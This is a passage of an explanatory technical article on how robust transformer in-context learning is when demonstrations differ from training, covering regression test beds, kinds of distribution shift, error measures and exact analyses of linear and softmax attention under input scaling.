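# Robustness of in-context learning when the demonstrations differ from those seen in training

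## What in-context learning is and how it is studied

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. For example, a language model given a few French words with their English translations, then one more French word, will usually translate the last word. Researchers study the robustness of this ability by examining what happens when the examples differ from those the model met in training, or contain errors. Accuracy might fall gradually as the difference grows, or it might collapse, and many researchers try to find out what determines which happens.

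The prompt is the model's whole input. It contains demonstrations, each an input paired with its output, and ends with a query, an input whose output the model must supply. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which has two demonstrations and a query. The correct output is "dog".

A numerical prompt works the same way. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, and the prompt reads "(1, 0) → 2, (0, 1) → −1, (3, 2) →". If the output is a weighted sum of the two numbers, the demonstrations fix the weights at 2 and −1, and the answer is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. But infinitely many other functions fit both demonstrations and give a different value at (3, 2). A learner therefore needs an assumption about the kind of function, and a model that learns in context can only have got that assumption from its training.

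The function that links inputs to outputs within one prompt is the task; here it is the weight vector (2, −1). The family from which tasks come, here all weighted sums of two numbers, is the function class. With $f$ for the task, a prompt with $k$ demonstrations is

$$(x_1, f(x_1), \dots, x_k, f(x_k), x_{\text{query}}).$$

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) uses almost the same formula for language models, with words in place of numbers. A tab separates each input from its output, a line break separates the demonstrations, and the model's most probable next token counts as its answer.

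The term "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented OpenAI's GPT-3. The paper describes two nested loops of learning. In the outer loop, training adjusts the model's weights over a huge number of texts. In the inner loop, which is in-context learning, the trained model adapts to the contents of a single prompt. The paper calls prompts zero-shot, one-shot or few-shot according to the number of demonstrations they contain.

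### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the models in this field are transformers, a neural-network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on a sequence of vectors. To process text, a program first splits it into tokens (common words or pieces of words), then looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines attention, which moves information between positions in the sequence, with a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

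Attention begins by multiplying the vector at each position by three learned matrices. This yields a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. (The terminology is unfortunate. Every position has a query vector, whereas the query in the sense used above is the last input of the prompt.) To update one position, the layer compares its query vector with the key vector at every position $j$ it may draw on, which gives a query-key score $z_j$. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights $a_j$ that add up to 1, and the result is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

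$$z_j=\frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}},\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_r e^{z_r}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where $d_h$ is the number of entries in the query and key vectors. Because softmax uses exponentials, it reacts strongly to the size of the scores. Three positions with scores 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Triple the scores to 6, 3 and 0, and the first position takes 0.95 of the weight. Some theoretical work leaves the softmax out and uses the raw scores as weights. The result, linear self-attention, is simple enough for mathematicians to compute exactly what training produces.

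A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and merges the results. GPT-style models also apply a mask that prevents each position from using information from later positions. One pass over a long prompt therefore yields a prediction after each demonstration, based only on the text up to that point.

The network adds the output of attention to the vector that went in, and does the same for the feed-forward part. This is called a residual connection. Between these steps, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation, usually followed by a learned rescaling. This discards the vector's overall size, so multiplying a vector by ten before normalisation gives the same result. GPT-type models normalise before each part of a layer and once more just before the step that reads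 off the prediction.

Phuong and Hutter (2022) explain in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* that a transformer with unmasked attention would treat its input as an unordered bag of words if it had no information about position. Transformers therefore usually add a positional encoding, a vector that depends only on the position in the sequence, to each embedding. Many models learn one such vector for each position up to a maximum length that the designer sets in advance. Training never adjusts the learned vector for a position that doesn't occur in the training data. Vaswani and colleagues instead used fixed sine and cosine waves, partly because they hoped the model would then handle sequences longer than those in training.

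### Linear regression as a test bed

It is hard to tell from a language model's behaviour whether it has learned anything from a prompt, because the demonstrations could merely point to a task it learned in training. For example, its training data may have included French–English word lists thousands of times. To avoid this problem, Garg and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on prompts made of numbers instead of language, with a new random task in each prompt. Most later experiments on small models follow their design.

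Their main experiment uses linear functions of 20 variables. For each training prompt, a program draws a weight vector $w$ from a 20-dimensional Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. It draws the inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ from the same distribution and computes each output, without noise, as $w^\top x_i$, the sum of the 20 products of weights and inputs. The model is a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 12 layers, 8 heads, vectors of 256 numbers and 9.5 million parameters. It has no vocabulary because the prompts contain numbers instead of words. A learned linear map turns each input or output into an embedding (each output first gets 19 zeros to match the length of an input), and a second learned map turns the final vector back into one number.

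Write $P^i$ for the part of a prompt that contains the first $i$ demonstrations and then the next input, $x_{i+1}$. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the model $M_\theta$ to minimise the average squared error over all these partial prompts:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\left(M_\theta(P^i)-w^\top x_{i+1}\right)^2\right].$$

The expectation is over random draws of $w$ and of the inputs, which is how the training distribution enters the objective. The objective measures accuracy only on prompts of the kind the program generates.

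Training took 500,000 steps with 64 new prompts per step, so the model saw 32 million different weight vectors, nearly all of them only once. To speed up training, Garg and colleagues began with inputs that had only 5 non-zero coordinates and with 11 pairs per prompt, then raised both numbers every 2,000 steps until they reached 20 coordinates and 41 pairs. At 20 dimensions, this gradual increase mostly saved time, and a model trained without it was about as good. At 50 dimensions, the error hardly fell without it. The 20-dimensional run took seven hours on a single graphics card, which partly explains why so many groups have repeated the design.

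The yardstick is least squares, the classical method that fits a linear function by minimising the squared error on the examples. Stack the demonstrations' inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and their outputs in a vector $y$. When there are at least 20 demonstrations, and their inputs span all 20 dimensions, the solution is

$$\hat w=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

and without noise it recovers $w$ exactly. With fewer than 20, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the standard choice is the shortest one. For this distribution that choice is also the best possible, because the weights are equally likely to point in any direction and the demonstrations carry no information about the directions they fail to cover.

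Garg and colleagues report the squared error divided by 20, which is the variance of $w^\top x$. Always answering zero therefore gives a normalised error of 1, so an error of 1 means that nothing was learned. Least squares has a normalised error of about 0.5 after ten demonstrations, when half the directions are still unknown, and 0 from the twentieth on. The transformer closely matched least squares, with a normalised error of 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40, averaged over 1,280 new prompts. Cruder methods, such as averaging the outputs of the nearest demonstrations, did far worse.

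In a second measurement, Garg and colleagues examined the function the model computes from a given set of demonstrations. They held the demonstrations fixed, varied the query slightly, and recorded how the prediction changed. For a linear fit, the prediction changes fastest in the direction of the estimated weight vector. The transformer's direction of steepest change aligned almost perfectly with the part of $w$ that the demonstrations determine, whether there were few demonstrations or many.

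The model is unlikely to have simply stored the weight vectors from training and looked up the one that best fits each prompt. Garg and colleagues calculated that even if it stored all 32 million training vectors and always chose the best one, its normalised error on a new task would be about 0.2, hundreds of times the transformer's error with 40 demonstrations. The error would be this high because random vectors in 20 dimensions lie far apart, so even 32 million of them leave wide gaps. In a variant of the experiment, training used only 10,000 distinct weight vectors. The best stored match would then have given an error of about 0.5, yet the trained model was nearly as accurate as the original. Storing whole prompts is even less plausible, because the inputs of 40 demonstrations amount to 800 random numbers.

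So the model computes something from the demonstrations, but the argument does not show how much this computation depends on the demonstrations resembling those in training.

### Two readings of the result

One interpretation is that the model has learned a general learning algorithm, something like least squares, which it runs on whatever demonstrations it receives. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that least squares is itself an in-context learner, since it takes examples and a query and returns a prediction. The transformer differs in that it learns its algorithm by training on random prompts, rather than having a person specify it.

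Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) made the fullest early case for this reading in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*. They proved that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out a step of gradient descent, which moves a guess at $w$ in the direction that reduces the error, or update an exact regression solution one demonstration at a time. The proof does not show that training finds such weights, so they also compared trained models with textbook methods on 8-dimensional problems. The normalised squared difference between a 16-layer model's predictions and those of least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of demonstrations. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, a version of least squares with a penalty on large weights. A single-layer model came closest to one step of gradient descent, though the match was poor.

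The other reading is that training produced a procedure that matches least squares on the training prompts but may not match it on others. One of Garg and colleagues' baselines shows how this could happen. It estimates the weights as the average of $y_i x_i over the demonstrations, without inverting a matrix. With enough demonstrations from the training distribution, the estimate converges to the right $w$, because inputs with variance 1 in every direction make the inversion unnecessary. If all the inputs are doubled, the same formula converges to $4w$, while least squares still returns $w$. The trained transformer is much more accurate than this baseline, so it must be using a better procedure. But that procedure could still depend on facts about the training distribution, and ordinary test prompts would not reveal this.

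When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the outputs, the model's predictions matched ridge regression with the penalty that is optimal for the particular mix of noise and weights in the data. This result fits either reading, because a general statistical algorithm might behave this way and so would a procedure tuned to one distribution.

In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) call the first reading the "received view" and define each reading. A model has in-distribution in-context learning if its error stays below a small tolerance for tasks, demonstrations and queries drawn as in training, once there are enough demonstrations to determine the task. It has distribution-independent in-context learning if the same holds for every task in the function class, every query, and every set of demonstrations that determines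 the task uniquely. Least squares meets the stricter definition for linear functions. Garg and colleagues' original definition is closer to the weaker one, since it requires only a low average error under stated distributions of tasks and inputs. Telling the two readings apart requires prompts from outside the training distribution.

That need explains why researchers put so much effort into models that only do regression. In the Gaussian experiment, a line of code defines the training distribution, so the experimenter knows exactly which prompts are unfamiliar. The experimenter can also change the inputs without changing the tasks, and can compute both the right answer and the best answer any method could give. Nobody can do this as precisely with a language model, because its training text runs to billions or trillions of words, and a task that looks new to the person writing the prompt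 may have appeared there in another form.

The small models may not learn from demonstrations by the same procedure as language models. They are trained only on prompts made of demonstrations, whereas a language model acquires the ability as a by-product of predicting ordinary text. Garg and colleagues left open how far large language models learn from demonstrations the way their regression models do.

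## Kinds of shift and ways to measure robustness

A prompt can differ from the training prompts in several ways, and a model may handle one difference but fail on another. Garg and colleagues introduced the notation used in much of the later work. In training, every input in a prompt, including the query, comes from one distribution, $D_X^{\text{train}}$, and the task comes from another, $D_F^{\text{train}}$. At test time, the demonstrations' inputs come from $D_X^{\text{test}}$, the query from $D_q^{\text{test}}$ and the task from $D_F^{\text{test}}$.

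Suppose a model was trained on prompts containing up to 40 noiseless demonstrations of $y = wx$, with the inputs and the slope $w$ each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each row of the table changes one thing about these prompts.

| Shift | Definition | Example | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift | $D_X^{\text{test}} \neq D_X^{\text{train}}$ | (10, 5), (−8, −4), query 12 | 6 |
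| Query shift | $D_q^{\text{test}} \neq D_X^{\text{test}}$ | (1, 0.5), (−0.4, −0.2), query 12 | 6 |
| Task shift | $D_F^{\text{test}} \neq D_F^{\text{train}}$, same function class | (1, 30), (−0.4, −12), query 0.5 | 15 |
| New function class | Test tasks lie outside the training family | (1, 1), (−2, 4), query 0.5 (the task is squaring) | 0.25 |
| Corruption | $y_i \neq f(x_i)$ for some demonstrations | (1, 0.5), (−0.4, 3), query 0.6 (the 3 should be −0.2) | 0.3 |
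| Longer prompt | More demonstrations than in any training prompt | 60 demonstrations with slope 0.5, query 0.6 | 0.3 |

### Shifts that are easy to confuse

Query shift compares the query with the demonstrations beside it, not with the training data. A perfectly ordinary query can therefore count as shifted. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) separates the possibilities for linear functions. If the demonstrations and the query move together to a new distribution, there is only input shift. If the demonstrations stay as in training and the query comes from a Gaussian with three times the standard deviation, there is only query shift. If the demonstrations move and the query stays, there are both. (Many papers call input shift "covariate shift", a term that also has a broader meaning, explained below.)

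Input shift and task shift can change the outputs in the same way. Tripling the inputs of a linear function triples its outputs, and so does tripling its weights. If errors grow along with the outputs, an experimenter has to vary the inputs and the weights separately to find the cause.

A task shift is a change in the distribution from which tasks are drawn, so a new task alone doesn't count as one. In the regression experiments, nearly every test prompt contains a weight vector that never occurred in training, but there is no task shift as long as the vector comes from the training distribution. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) make this distinction explicit in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, and note that theoretical work on in-context learning often covers only new tasks from the old distribution. A single prompt may not reveal a shift,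 because a slope of 2, for example, is plausible whether slopes have variance 1 or 4.

Whether a test counts as a task shift or a new function class depends on how the training class is defined. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) describes models trained separately on linear functions, weighted sums of squared inputs and small neural networks, then tested on functions outside their own class. A linear function is not a weighted sum of squares, so it belongs to a new class for the model trained on those sums. If that model had been trained on all polynomials of degree two or less, a linear function would have been a familiar kind of task, with the coefficients of its second-degree terms equal to zero.

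Garg and colleagues classify noisy outputs as task shift, as does *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. It is more useful to treat corruption separately. After a task shift, the demonstrations still give correct values of the function the model must predict, whereas corrupted demonstrations give wrong ones. The prompt alone may not show which has happened, because the corrupted row of the table could equally be a correct sample from some curve. Telling the two apart then requires knowing how the data were produced.

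Prompts longer than those seen in training can sharply increase a transformer's error, even though extra correct demonstrations do not harm least squares. In *Trained Transformers*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett trained GPT-2-type models on prompts with 40, 70 or 100 demonstrations, and the error spiked as soon as a test prompt exceeded the training length. They suspect the cause is the position vectors beyond that length, which were untrained. They could not explain why the spike shrank when the inputs had a larger variance.

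### One prompt, two right answers

Some shifts change only which prompts occur, while others change the best answer to a given prompt. The model's errors need to be interpreted differently in the two cases.

In classical statistics, covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and output stays the same. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, apply this idea to whole prompts. A "covariate shift over prompts" changes how often different prompts appear, but not the expected output for a given prompt $p$, $\mathbb{E}[y\mid p]$. In their example, a model trains on mostly positive inputs and is then tested on negative ones. If the outputs become noisy at test time, the expected output changes too, even for a prompt that could have come from the training data.

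Suppose that the slope $w$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the prompt contains the single demonstration (1, 1). Without noise, the slope must be 1. If the output contains noise of variance 1, the demonstration might reflect a slope of 1 and no noise, a slope of 0 and noise of 1, or many other combinations. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of the slope is proportional to

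$$e^{-w^2/2}\cdot e^{-(1-w)^2/2}.$$

The first factor is largest at $w=0$ and the second at $w=1$. Their product is largest at $w=0.5$, which is also the mean. For a query of 2, the best prediction is therefore 2 if the outputs are noiseless and 1 if they are noisy, even though the prompt is the same.

No model can give both answers. If a model trained on noiseless prompts predicts 2, it is doing what it was trained to do, so scoring it against 1 penalises it for a change it cannot detect from the prompt. This objection is weaker when there are many demonstrations, because noise then shows up as scatter around the line.

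Input shift, query shift and longer prompts do not change the best answer as long as the task is independent of the inputs. Corruption changes the best answer, and a new function class usually does too. For instance, after the demonstrations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the answer at 2 is 2 if the task is linear and 8 if the task is cubing.

Task shift is harder to classify. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats it as a special case of covariate shift over prompts, in which the inputs keep their distribution and the tasks stay independent of them. The paper contrasts this with "concept shift", where the mapping from prompt to output changes. The classification is exact when noiseless demonstrations determine the task. Otherwise, the best answer also depends on how common each task is. In the noisy example, raising the variance of the slopes from 1 to 100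 would change the best estimate from 0.5 to 0.99.

### What training leaves undetermined

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz also work out what a perfectly trained model would compute. For any prompt, the expected squared error is the squared gap between the prediction and $\mathbb{E}[y\mid p]$ plus the variance of $y$ given the prompt. The model affects only the first term, so to reach the lowest possible loss it must predict $\mathbb{E}[y\mid p]$ on practically every prompt in the support of the training distribution, roughly the set of prompts that training could produce.

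For linear tasks, let the weight vectors be Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and let the noise have variance $\sigma^2$. With the demonstrations' inputs as the rows of $X$ and their outputs in $y$, the best model is

$$M^*(p)=x_{\text{query}}^\top\left(X^\top X+\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1}\right)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

If $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, this is ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$, which becomes the least-squares fit with the smallest norm as the noise shrinks to zero. The same formula holds for non-Gaussian weights if the prediction must be linear in the query and in the demonstrated outputs.

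Least squares is not always optimal, even without noise. Suppose two weights each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the only demonstration is (1, 0) → 1. Least squares estimates the weights as (1, 0). The better estimate is (1, 0.8), because a large first weight tends to come with a large second one.

These results partly explain why transformers closely match least squares. Any sufficiently flexible model should do so after enough training on the same prompts, whatever procedure it uses internally. The match is therefore not evidence for one reading of Garg and colleagues' result over the other.

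The theorems give no guarantees outside the support of the training distribution. For example, if the training data follow $y=wx$ with inputs $x$ and slopes $w$ between −1 and 1, no output exceeds 1 in size. A model that computes $wx$ and a model that computes $wx$ but cuts off anything above 1 or below −1 would therefore both have zero training loss. With a slope of 5 and a query of 1, the first predicts 5 and the second predicts 1. Which kind of model training produces depends on what Ahuja and Lopez-Paz call "inductive biases", the tendencies that come from the architecture, the optimiser and the loss function.

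A Gaussian distribution has no such edge, since its density is positive everywhere, but inputs far out in its tail almost never appear in training. Tripling the inputs in Garg and colleagues' 20-dimensional experiment raises their typical squared length from 20 to 180. The chance that a given training input is that long is about 1 in $10^{27}$, and the training run contained only about 1.3 billion inputs, so errors on such prompts had practically no effect on the loss. For this reason, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz centred their test inputs in the tail of the training distribution.

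Garg and colleagues trained models with different random seeds. The models had similar errors on ordinary prompts and on most kinds of shifted prompt, but their errors varied widely when the inputs changed scale, even with 10-dimensional inputs. A trained model's robustness may therefore depend partly on its random seed.

### Measures of error

Raw squared error is hard to interpret when a shift changes the size of the outputs. Normalised error corrects for this. Garg and colleagues' division by 20 is a special case of the general formula:

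$$\text{normalised error}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\hat y)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[y^2\right]},$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction. Both averages must refer to the test prompts. If 20 weights of variance 1 all triple, the average squared output rises from 20 to 180, and an experimenter who goes on dividing by 20 will give the zero predictor a score of 9 instead of 1.

Naim and colleagues report both raw and normalised error for the same runs. They trained a transformer on straight lines with coefficients between −1 and 1, then widened the range of the coefficients. At ten times the training range, the raw error was 27.1, about three million times its starting value. The normalised error was 0.65, which means the model still did somewhat better than always answering zero. Readers couldn't tell this from the raw error alone.

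Even normalised error should be compared with a reference method's error, because some prompts are impossible to answer well. In one of Garg and colleagues' tests, the query is at right angles to every demonstration's input, so the demonstrations contain no information about its output. The best achievable normalised error is then 1, so the transformer's error of about 1 is close to optimal.

Excess error is the model's error minus that of a reference method on the same prompts. Liu and colleagues use the best predictor of the type under study as the reference, and under shift they use the best one for the test distribution. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, set a similarly demanding standard. They count in-context learning as successful only if its error nearly matches that of a ridge estimator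 that uses the true noise level and the true mean and covariance of the test tasks. Garg and colleagues used a milder standard for noisy outputs, comparing their model with ordinary least squares, reasoning that a model trained without noise could not be expected to learn the optimal penalty.

The earlier example shows that these standards can give very different results for the same model. With one noisy demonstration at input 1 and a query of 1, the average squared error (measured against the true line) is 1 for least squares, 0.5 for the best ridge estimator, and 1 for always answering zero. A model that copies least squares perfectly therefore has no excess error by the milder standard, twice the achievable error by the stricter one, and the same normalised error as a model that has learned nothing and always answers zero.

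Average error can also hide rare, large errors. A model that is perfect on 99 per cent of prompts and has a squared error of 100 on the rest has the same average as one with a squared error of 1 on every prompt. Naim and colleagues' definition of distribution-independent learning allows no exceptions, so it is a worst-case standard. Work on adversarial demonstrations also needs a worst-case measure, because an attacker will look for the prompts that cause the largest errors. Prompt length matters too. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports the lowest error over all prompt lengths, which could hide any worsening as demonstrations are added, although in that study the average over lengths and the error at full length behaved similarly.

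The size of a shift can be measured by the scaling factor when only the scale changes, or more generally by the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand, this is the smallest average distance the sand must move to turn one heap into the other. Moving a Gaussian sideways by 3 gives a distance of 3, and widening its standard deviation from 1 to 3 gives about 1.6. Liu and colleagues use a two-level version. They treat each task as a distribution over input-output pairs and compute the Wasserstein distance between tasks. The distance between the training and test collections is then the smallest average task-to-task distance needed to turn one collection into the other. Under smoothness conditions, they prove that the error changes at most in proportion to this distance, though the constant may be large.

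No single distance captures everything relevant about a shift. Suppose every training task has weights that are a multiple of (1, 0, 0) or of (0, 1, 0). The new tasks (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) are equally far from the nearest training task, but only (1, 1, 0) is in the span of the training tasks (the set of all their linear combinations). *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes gaps inside this span from directions outside it, and measures the shift as an angle.

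### Graceful degradation and collapse

Garg and colleagues wrote that their model's error "degrades gracefully" when it stayed close to that of least squares. Naim and colleagues described a "cliff-shaped collapse" when error jumped while least squares remained exact. Both descriptions compare the model with a reference method, so the definitions should too. Graceful degradation means that the error grows gradually with the size of the shift and stays near that of a suitable reference method. Collapse means that the error rises by orders of magnitude over a small increase in shift, such as a doubling of scale, while a reference method stays accurate. Some results fit neither definition, such as error that grows steadily but is far above that of the reference method.

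A suitable reference predictor receives the same demonstrations as the model and makes assumptions that the training prompts would support. For noiseless linear tasks, this predictor is least squares. The invented figures below, all normalised errors, show what can go wrong with a different reference.

| Scale of the shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
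| Model B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Least squares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the error by ten, model A's error rises by two steps between scales 1 and 2. Model B's error rises by less than one step over the whole range, so model B looks robust. On an ordinary axis, model A's error rises slightly from the bottom of the plot, while model B's rises steeply. Model A has the lower error at every scale. It seems fragile on the logarithmic axis mainly because its initial error was so small that even a small increase multiplied it many times.

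The choice of reference method can mislead in the same way. Model B's curve stays close to that of the nearest-neighbour method, so its degradation would look graceful on a plot of only those two curves. Compared with least squares, which solves every prompt exactly, Model B learns poorly and gets steadily worse.

Model A meets the definition of collapse between scales 1 and 2, but a normalised error of 0.01 is good enough for many purposes. Reporting a collapse therefore means little without also reporting how large the error becomes. Naim and colleagues' straight-line experiment shows this. When the range of the coefficients doubled, the normalised error rose about a thousandfold, from 0.00002 to 0.02, while least squares stayed exact. This meets the definition of collapse, but most of the increase that matters in practice came later and more gradually, with errors of 0.15 at three times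 the training range, 0.37 at five times and 0.65 at ten. On a linear axis, the error climbs without a sudden jump and slowly flattens.

Nadaraya–Watson regression averages the demonstrated outputs, giving more weight to those whose inputs are near the query. At twice the training range, the transformer was still more accurate than this method, with a raw error of 0.04 against 0.09. At ten times the training range, the transformer's error was about ten times the simpler method's.

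## When the inputs change

Mathematicians can calculate exactly how an input shift affects one simplified model, a single layer of linear self-attention. The calculation explains why such a model can handle almost any query but still fail when the demonstrations' inputs change. Full transformers do much better on some of the same tests, and the exact results for the simplified model provide a baseline for measuring the difference.

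### One layer of linear attention

The calculation comes from *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett give the layer one column per demonstration, containing its input and output, and a final column for the query, with a zero in place of the missing output. The layer's prediction appears in the position of that zero. The training tasks are noiseless linear functions whose weights have variance 1. The inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance matrix $\Lambda$, which describes how widely the inputs spread in each direction. Each training prompt has $N$ demonstrations.

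They proved that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), started from suitable weights, reaches the lowest loss that this kind of layer can achieve. Given a test prompt with $M$ demonstrations, the trained layer predicts

$$\hat y=x_{\text{query}}^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\left(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_i x_i\right),\qquad \Gamma=\Lambda+\frac1N\left(\Lambda+\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\,I\right),$$

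where $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the input variances and $I$ is the identity matrix. When the training prompts are long, the term with $1/N$ is negligible and $\Gamma$ is practically equal to $\Lambda$.

Least squares has the same formula, except that it replaces $\Gamma$ with $\frac1M\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, the second-moment matrix of the prompt's inputs. Least squares therefore measures the spread of the inputs in the prompt, while the layer relies on the spread of the training inputs, which its weights store.

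Consider a query shift first. Since $y_i=x_i^\top w$, the average in the layer's formula equals the prompt's second-moment matrix times $w$. If there are many demonstrations and their inputs come from the training distribution, that matrix is close to $\Lambda$, so

$$\hat y\approx x_{\text{query}}^\top\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda w=x_{\text{query}}^\top w.$$

With a long prompt, the matrices cancel and the prediction is correct, wherever the query comes from. With a shorter prompt, the estimated weights will be slightly wrong. A query vector with a larger norm increases the resulting error and the correct output by the same factor, so the normalised error stays the same. The exception is a query that depends on the demonstrations, such as one that points in a direction they don't cover.

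Now multiply every input in the prompt by $c$, including the query, and compute the outputs from the new inputs. The second-moment matrix becomes $c^2\Lambda$, but the layer still divides by $\Lambda$:

$$\hat y\approx x_{\text{query}}^\top\Lambda^{-1}\left(c^2\Lambda\right)w=c^2\,x_{\text{query}}^\top w.$$

The prediction is now $c^2$ times the correct output. Suppose the training inputs were single numbers with variance 1, and the prompt is "(2, 1), (−2, −1), query 2". The average of $y_i x_i$ is 2, so the layer uses a slope of 2 and predicts 4. Least squares divides that average by 4, the mean of the squared inputs, which gives the true slope of 0.5 and the correct output of 1. The error comes entirely from the demonstrations, because scaling only the query would still give the correct output.

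The normalised error is $(c^2-1)^2$. It stays below 1 when the inputs shrink, because the prediction only moves towards zero, but it has no upper limit when they grow. Shifting the mean has a similar effect. If single-number inputs keep variance 1 but have mean $m$, their average square is $1+m^2$, so the prediction is $1+m^2$ times the correct output. With a mean of 2, the normalised error is 16.

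### More layers, and softmax

Additional layers can make this worse. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses a stack of $L$ identical linear attention layers, each of which performs a step of gradient descent on the estimate of $w$. When all the training prompts have the same input covariance and are very long, one step with the stored matrix gives the exact answer, so adding layers brings no benefit.

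On a prompt with scaled inputs, the first step does not reach the correct estimate, and each layer multiplies the remaining error in the estimate by $1-c^2$. After $L$ layers, the normalised error is $(1-c^2)^{2L}$. This follows from Bordelon and colleagues' general formula for a change of covariance, and for one layer it agrees with the result above.

| Scaling factor $c$ | Prediction ÷ correct output, one layer | Normalised error, one layer | Normalised error, four layers |
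|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.036 | 0.000002 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 0.044 | 0.000004 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 9 | 64 | 16.8 million |

Each layer removes part of the error when $c$ is below $\sqrt2$, about 1.41, but overshoots by more than the previous layer when $c$ is above it. The four-layer model therefore looks very robust to a 10 per cent change in scale, but its predictions are useless at $c=1.5$ and far worse at $c=2$. This meets the full definition of a collapse, because least squares stays exact at every scale. The one-layer model also meets the definition, although its error changes smoothly with $c$ and has no threshold.

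Bordelon and colleagues also rotated the covariance, which keeps the variances the same but changes their directions. The error grew with the angle of rotation at every depth.

It might seem that softmax, which linear attention leaves out, would solve the problem. For Gaussian inputs and very long prompts it doesn't. Softmax weights each demonstration by $e^{a^\top x_i}$, where the vector $a$ is a learned matrix times the query. Weighting a Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance $\Sigma$ in this way moves its mean to $\Sigma a$ and changes nothing else, so the weighted average of the outputs is

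$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{a^\top x}\,w^\top x\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{a^\top x}\right]}=w^\top\Sigma a.$$

This is again a fixed matrix applied to the covariance of the test inputs, and scaling the inputs again introduces the factor $c^2$. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) proves the equivalence for an unlimited number of demonstrations, and *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) bounds the difference for finite prompts. The equivalence requires enough demonstrations that no small group of them receives most of the softmax weight, so softmax attention can behave quite differently from linear attention in short prompts.

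Demir and Doğan studied an approximation of softmax attention that keeps its normalisation, so the weights still add up to 1. The normalisation in effect subtracts the mean from the demonstrations' inputs, so this model, unlike linear attention, tolerates a change in that mean. It does not tolerate a change in the inputs' covariance.

Their proposed repair is to change the attention temperature, $\tau$, the number by which a layer divides its scores before the softmax. In the linear formula, it is easy to see why this should work: dividing the scores by $c^2$ cancels the unwanted factor. Demir and Doğan derived the best temperature for a model trained on inputs and weights of variance 1. If the test inputs have variance $a$ in each of $d$ directions, the weights have variance $b$, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the prompt has length $l$, it is approximately

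$$\tau_{\text{opt}}\approx a+\frac1l\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{b}+ad\right).$$

For long prompts, the best temperature approaches $a$, which is $c^2$ when the inputs have been multiplied by $c$. In simulations with 50-dimensional inputs, a covariance shift raised the model's error, and using the best temperature brought the error back close to that of the optimal ridge estimator. The model did not need retraining, but this correction requires estimating the new variance and setting the temperature to match.

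A single temperature can correct a change in the overall scale of the inputs but not one that differs between directions. Suppose a model trained on inputs with variance 1 receives two-dimensional inputs with variances 1 and 4. The linear formula gives a normalised error of 7.2. The best temperature reduces this to 0.11, mostly by correcting the direction with the larger variance, but it increases the error in the other direction.

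### Varying the covariance in training

All these models trained on a single input distribution, so training didn't require them to learn to measure the spread of the inputs. One remedy is to vary that spread between training prompts, which Zhang, Frei and Bartlett tried with the linear layer. For every prompt, they drew a separate variance for each input coordinate from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so larger variances were less likely.

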